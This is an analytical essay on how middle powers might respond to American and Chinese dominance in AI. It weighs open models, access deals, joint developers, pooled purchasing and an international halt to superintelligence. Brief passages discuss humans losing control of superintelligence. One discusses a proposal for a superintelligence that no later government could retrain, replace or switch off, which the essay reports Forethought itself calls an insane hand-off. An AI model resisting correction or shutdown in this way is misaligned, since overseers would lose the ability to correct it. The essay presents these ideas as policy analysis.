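On the favourable view, Chinese developers have helped poor countries by releasing open models. No African state could pay to train a model like K3, but a university or a bank can now run one, inspect how it behaves and adapt it to local needs. The open Chinese models that UK AISI tested also cost much less to run than the older closed models it compared them with. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. China has also promised training through WAICO, which could provide some of the skilled people needed to use these models.

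Sceptics argue that African countries would be exchanging one foreign supplier for another. They would still depend on Chinese companies to publish the next model and on Beijing to allow it. The Institute for Security Studies mentions similar worries about Huawei and ZTE, including dependence on one vendor, cybersecurity and control of data. It also notes that the Chinese state loan contracts available to researchers contain unusually extensive confidentiality clauses. If a government finances a data centre with such a loan, its citizens may not learn what they owe or what the lender can claim.

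African states have some bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, dominates cobalt production and has set quotas on it. But the institute argues that having several potential partners helps a government only if it can credibly refuse one, choose another or act together with its neighbours. Cobalt also goes mainly into batteries, so it gives Congo little direct influence over the supply of AI.

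Which view is right depends more on where the model runs than on which country made it. Beijing could not switch off a copy running in Nairobi, just as it could not switch off the Chinese models that Sarvam hosts in India. Changing models is also fairly easy. A developer who has kept the Swahili training material can use it to adapt another open model in days or weeks, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment in a national network would take years. A government worried about dependence on China therefore has more reason to be careful about networks, data centres and loans than about downloaded models.

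## Proposals for countries that cannot build frontier AI

Several proposals for middle powers assume that American and Chinese developers race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that the winner gains enough power to override every other state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a change in international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". If AI instead improves gradually, an Indian company or a Kenyan hospital can manage well with open models.

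The fear of being left behind depends on a feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research and the leader pulls further ahead. In the June 2026 interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht adds that restricted releases give followers less to observe and copy. He estimates that open models trail the frontier by about four months and expects the gap to grow.

### Forethought's threat to turn to China

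Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a two-stage plan in May 2026 for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States could end up producing 99 per cent of the world's output. But it also assumes that an American victory over China is uncertain enough that Washington still needs its allies.

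In the first stage, allies keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances. They demand the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. To get this, they host secure data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and use frontier models so widely that cutting them off would cost the developers a lot of revenue. They also support American foreign policy. If Washington still refuses access and Beijing offers it, they sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

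Forethought thinks access to frontier AI alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI needs factories, skilled people and trusted brands to create value, and most of those are outside the United States. Inventors of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small share of the gains, and competition between AI companies could keep prices low. This argument holds only while those other inputs stay scarce. If robots can build new factories in the United States, for example, Germany will lose much of the bargaining power its factories give it.

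The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the first stage. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would leave a country better off than backing down. Any country can already download Chinese models without changing sides, so this puts little pressure on Washington. Diverting chip equipment to China would create far more pressure, but American law covers much of that equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. Preparing to defect would also undermine the trust that countries are meant to earn by supporting American foreign policy. Forethought concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

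It also suggests a way to make a bargain last. Once governments understand what is at stake, allies could demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. The United States would have to give foreign governments the power to destroy its most valuable assets, and using that power could start a war.

The second stage is a backup in case the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Allies would first ask for a slowdown. They would also demand that developers design superintelligence to refuse to help any government disempower other states. Americans could still become as rich as they liked, so on the optimistic view they would give up only the option of disempowering other states, which they don't want.

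This would bind Washington only if no later government could retrain, replace or switch off the system. Forethought calls that an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". Allies couldn't verify that permanence by inspecting a training run, because it depends on whether people and other AI systems together could ever overpower the system that refuses. The plan's more modest first steps are easier to defend. Allies could ask now to see the rules for how AI used in the American government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

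### Adopting AI well

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies rather than in building it. A week earlier, Leicht had argued on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, for importing frontier systems. The premise is that most of the benefit goes to people who use AI well, as long as somebody will sell it to them.

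In the June interview, Leicht says this would require labour markets at home that let people move quickly to tasks AI does badly. Otherwise, he argues, companies that combine workers with AI will lose to rivals that employ almost nobody, and the protected jobs will disappear anyway. He would subsidise junior jobs so that young people can still learn a trade. He would fund the transition through corporate income tax, because a tax on tokens would discourage AI use. But he has no fully satisfactory solution for the revenue that treasuries will lose as income shifts from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed capital.

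This advice holds up well whether AI progress is fast or slow, and a government can follow it without waiting for allies. Its weakness is that a supplier can withdraw the product, as happened with the June order four months after Leicht and Ball published.

Leicht proposes a "compute-for-access" deal. A country builds data centres quickly and offers the capacity to American developers, who promise in return to sell it any model they sell in America. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, because an unrelated dispute can easily wreck a treaty. A developer with billions invested abroad would also lobby against an export ban.

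The June order shows the limits of a contract that promises equal access. While the models were unavailable to Americans too, Anthropic could have kept that promise without supplying anyone. Once Washington restored access only for selected American organisations, no contract with Anthropic could have overridden that decision, though lobbying might have shortened the ban.

### The Alliance Engine and Caffarra's reply

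By October 2026 Leicht had developed the idea further in an essay, "Alliance Engine". He had been sceptical of Europe's enthusiasm for industrial AI, but now saw industrial AI as the basis of a bargain. American developers would supply the models, and allied manufacturers would supply factories, data and expertise. Governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures and relax rules on industrial data. Each side would need the other's contribution, so neither could take all the gains.

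The economist Cristina Caffarra, who wants Europe to build its own technology, rejects almost all of this. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she argues that the plan would move Europe's dependence from cloud computing to manufacturing. A month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argued that the side with more bargaining power gets the profits, and that a manufacturer loses bargaining power once it has built its production around one developer's model, because it no longer has an alternative. She also doubts that contracts can protect the manufacturer, because circumstances change and long-term promises are rarely enforceable.

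Her historical example is the app store. Europeans expected fair terms from Apple and Google because an app store needs apps, but with two stores and two million apps, each store could do without almost any one developer.

Economists call this a hold-up problem, and its severity depends on how good the customer's best alternative is. Suppose a machine builder earns €100 million a year with an American model built into its factories, and would earn €60 million after switching to the best alternative. The supplier can raise its price by almost €40 million a year before the company leaves. If a good open-weight model would let the company earn €95 million, the supplier can raise its price by at most €5 million.

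Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far the alternatives lag behind American models. Caffarra thinks open-weight models have narrowed the gap enough that Europe need not accept whatever terms come with American ones, while Leicht expects the gap to widen. If he is right, European companies will want the American models badly, but the partnership he proposes will also become more dangerous for them. A manufacturer can lower the risk by keeping its data and control software in a form that works with several models. Caffarra also doubts that a factory's trade secrets, prices and contracts would stay in Europe, since a model that runs the factory needs access to them.

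Leicht urges governments to screen foreign takeovers aggressively. He warns that a country selling a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now could lose its stake in the AI economy for decades.

In October 2026 the German government took a step in this direction by signing a declaration of intent with Nvidia on AI models for industrial machines and robots (Daws, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*, 2026). The declaration falls short of Leicht's bargain, because it commits neither side to much and Nvidia mainly sells chips.

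### A jointly funded frontier developer

Leicht thinks owning a frontier model is the only real protection if access matters as much as he fears and Washington is as unpredictable as it looked in June. He estimates that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years, using about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At two kilowatts each, the chips would need six gigawatts, more than the planned capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus.

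Leicht's ideal coalition is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. $125 billion a year is about 0.4 per cent of their combined economic output. He adds about $100 billion to the cost for every six months of delay, which is more than the $62.5 billion the project would spend in that time.

The developer would work like a private company, with highly paid engineers and little political interference, and one official from each country would deal with that country's government. Treasuries would have to treat it like the purchase of a warplane, from which they expect no profit. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal, also recommends a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

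But CERN and Airbus did not depend on a rival government for their most important equipment. Leicht expects Washington to resist an allied frontier model with tariffs, cuts in intelligence sharing and export bans on Nvidia's chips. It could also deny the project access to American coding agents, which would make its engineers much slower. A government that considered Fable too dangerous for foreigners would be unlikely to help Europeans build their own version.

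Leicht proposes threatening to withhold Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory. But he expects South Korea, Japan and Britain to prefer their own deals with Washington, which would leave Canada and part of Europe to start the project alone. That group could withhold the Dutch machines but not the memory, and a Dutch embargo would work slowly. Leicht doubts the project will happen.

*The Future's Not Set*, a Substack essay, proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and bargain jointly for access to frontier AI before trying to build a frontier developer together. If the bargaining worked, they would save $500 billion, and if the coalition fell apart, they would have learned cheaply that it could not have run a frontier developer. But on Leicht's figures, two years of unsuccessful bargaining would add $400 billion to the cost of the fallback.

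European countries have agreed to set up a public-private laboratory for frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will have just over €1 billion at first and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. This initial funding is about 0.25% of Leicht's estimate. The laboratory could train researchers and test whether governments can run such a project together, but it could not match an American developer.

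### Pooling purchases and capacity

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a lower goal called modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, and keep control of applications at home. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where buyers care about who operates the software as well as its price. They would have little hope of competing on price alone, since China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

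The best part of the plan is that it uses money governments already spend. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. The EU's July 2026 tender for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money, and moving 0.5% of a year's purchases to shared AI suppliers would match that sum. Companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did. Brookings contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association but little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for.

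Countries would get access to shared systems in proportion to what they contributed, and a large majority could overrule a single objector. A practical start would be Noetra, a Japanese venture that is developing models for robots and is backed by 44 companies and organisations.

Money and time are the main difficulties. Brookings estimates that the effort needs several hundred billion dollars and that existing European and national programmes could plausibly supply only tens of billions. Noetra plans its robotics model for around 2030 and will train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could delay its hardware. A shared hospital system could be very useful unless superintelligence arrives before then, in which case it will not protect anyone's sovereignty.

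Brookings also expects American pressure, perhaps through chip licences or security ties. In its draft letter on Pax Silica, the State Department objected to "duplicative" initiatives in general, so officials could use the same objection against a purely allied project. Brookings nevertheless advises against using supply-chain positions as threats, because that would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid.

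Chatham House's proposals have also moved towards coordination. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommended four national approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a great power. In June, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) drew on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to advance cooperation among them.

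Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is much more pessimistic about global rules. It describes coordination as close to impossible under present conditions and advises governments to prepare proposals for the aftermath of an AI crisis. The two positions are compatible, because Japan and Germany can buy software together without Beijing's permission but can't regulate Chinese developers without it.

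### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts one of three outcomes if nobody prevents a race to superintelligence: one superpower gains permanent dominance, a superpower that is falling behind starts a major war by attacking its rival's AI programme, or people lose control of the AI, possibly leading to human extinction.

The paper finds that middle powers can do little about the AI race alone. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay it by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten to retaliate against dangerous AI development, but the threat would be hard to believe because it would be unclear exactly what would trigger retaliation, and the retaliation could not be gradual.

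What remains is to support one superpower and hope for the best, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". It pays off only if four things happen:

1. The superpowers avoid a devastating war.
2. The patron develops superintelligence first.
3. The patron keeps control of it.
4. The patron then respects the sovereignty of a country that can no longer resist.

The chance of all four is a product:

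P(success) = P(no war) × P(patron first) × P(control) × P(respect)

Each factor after the first is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. The paper gives no numbers, but made-up values show how quickly the product falls.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

Someone fairly optimistic about the United States might put the probability of avoiding war at 85 per cent, winning at 80, control at 70 and respect at 60. The wager would then have about a 29 per cent chance of success.

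These steps are not independent, so multiplying four separate guesses can mislead. A patron with a large lead is more likely to win and can take more care over control. But its rival has more reason to attack before the patron wins, and the patron needs its allies less once it has won. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on how they are linked.

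Even if the result is low, alignment may still be better than neutrality, because war and loss of control would harm a neutral country too. Suppose we add two assumptions to the optimist's figures: a victorious rival would respect the sovereignty of the patron's ally only 10 per cent of the time, and either winner would respect a neutral country's sovereignty 40 per cent of the time. The ally then keeps its sovereignty in about 30 per cent of cases and the neutral country in about 24 per cent. On these numbers the wager is bad but neutrality is slightly worse, so the argument is stronger against the race than against choosing a side in it.

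The whole model depends on the feedback loop in AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says in its summary that outcomes are harder to predict if progress levels off before that loop takes hold. Middle powers would still face risks, such as foreign companies automating much of their economies, but they would have time to respond.

### An international halt

The follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, concludes that middle powers should try to stop the race. They would sign a binding agreement without waiting for either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research crossed agreed limits, all members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could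 claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population, so that no small group had to face retaliation alone. Leicht's ideal coalition has about 30 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of world population. The rich allies would therefore need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, to bring the agreement into force.

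The hope is that rising costs would eventually persuade one superpower to join, leaving the other isolated. Members would then check each other's compliance under rules like those drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that campaigns for a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how states that distrust each other could verify compliance, and includes limited cyber and military operations against violators as a last resort. MIRI argues elsewhere that a halt can work without every country, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud services. Middle powers have many of the factories, but American companies own most of the cloud services.

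*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the sceptics' view that each superpower would cheat on an agreement to stop because it gains by racing whatever the other does. The result depends on how dangerous superintelligence is to the country that builds it. If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, a country whose rivals had stopped would gain by continuing only if the chance of losing control were below one in eleven. Above that, it would prefer to stop too. But if its rivals are still racing, it remains in danger even if it stops, so each side needs proof that the other has stopped.

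Public opinion might help. The same paper cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building something that could wipe out humanity. Miotti co-wrote the wager paper and runs the campaign group ControlAI.

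Leicht objects that an equal slowdown would not affect the superpowers equally. The United States has bet much of its economy on advanced AI, while China would use the time to catch up in chipmaking. He also thinks a ban on "superintelligence" is too vague to enforce, and would instead ban closed loops in which AI improves itself faster than governments can monitor.

The halt would succeed only if enough countries joined, a superpower gave in before it thought victory was near, inspections worked, and the pressure did not cause a war. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the halt would be as unlikely to succeed as the wager in the table's last row. Its supporters can reply that a successful halt removes the danger for everyone, while a successful wager leaves the vassal at its patron's mercy. That is a good reason to try diplomacy early, when failure would do little harm, but a much weaker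 reason to impose embargoes on the country that supplies a member's AI and perhaps its defence.

### Where the plans conflict

| Plan | Does it assume fast progress? | Trust needed in a patron | What could start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Yes | Some at first, since allies keep supplying chips | Access deals, stakes in AI companies |
| Adopting AI well | No | Moderate, since suppliers can leave | Most of it, country by country |
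| Alliance Engine | No, but it assumes that frontier models stay clearly better | High | Joint ventures |
| Joint developer | Yes | Little once built, but it needs American chips first | A small laboratory |
| Shared purchasing | No | Moderate, mainly for chips | Joint tenders |
| Halt | Yes | None, but inspections must work | Treaty talks |

A country cannot follow all of these plans at once. Forethought wants allies to help the United States beat China, whereas joining a halt would require them to punish the United States for trying. It would also require them to restrict imports of the American models that Leicht and Ball want countries to adopt. An allied frontier developer would add another competitor to the race. Forethought advises against building one, and lists fiercer competition among the risks of strengthening middle powers at all.

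Adoption and shared purchasing are fairly easy to combine. Both would be useful if progress slowed, and neither requires making threats. They offer little protection in the most severe scenario, but a government that has pooled its purchases and kept its systems portable would be better placed to join a larger coalition later.

### Steps by governments in 2026

Governments have so far preferred access, small joint projects and safety rules to the drastic plans. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The June order gave the allies a reason to want such a scheme.

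In September the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that they also raised the possibility of an international oversight body. This is the closest governments have come to the coalition that supporters of a halt want, but mandatory testing would let development continue.

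Britain has since made control of AI a theme of its 2027 G20 presidency. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Krasodomski thinks Britain can lead on such safeguards but needs the support of the United States and China (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). Both belong to the G20, so Britain can at least put the proposal to them directly.
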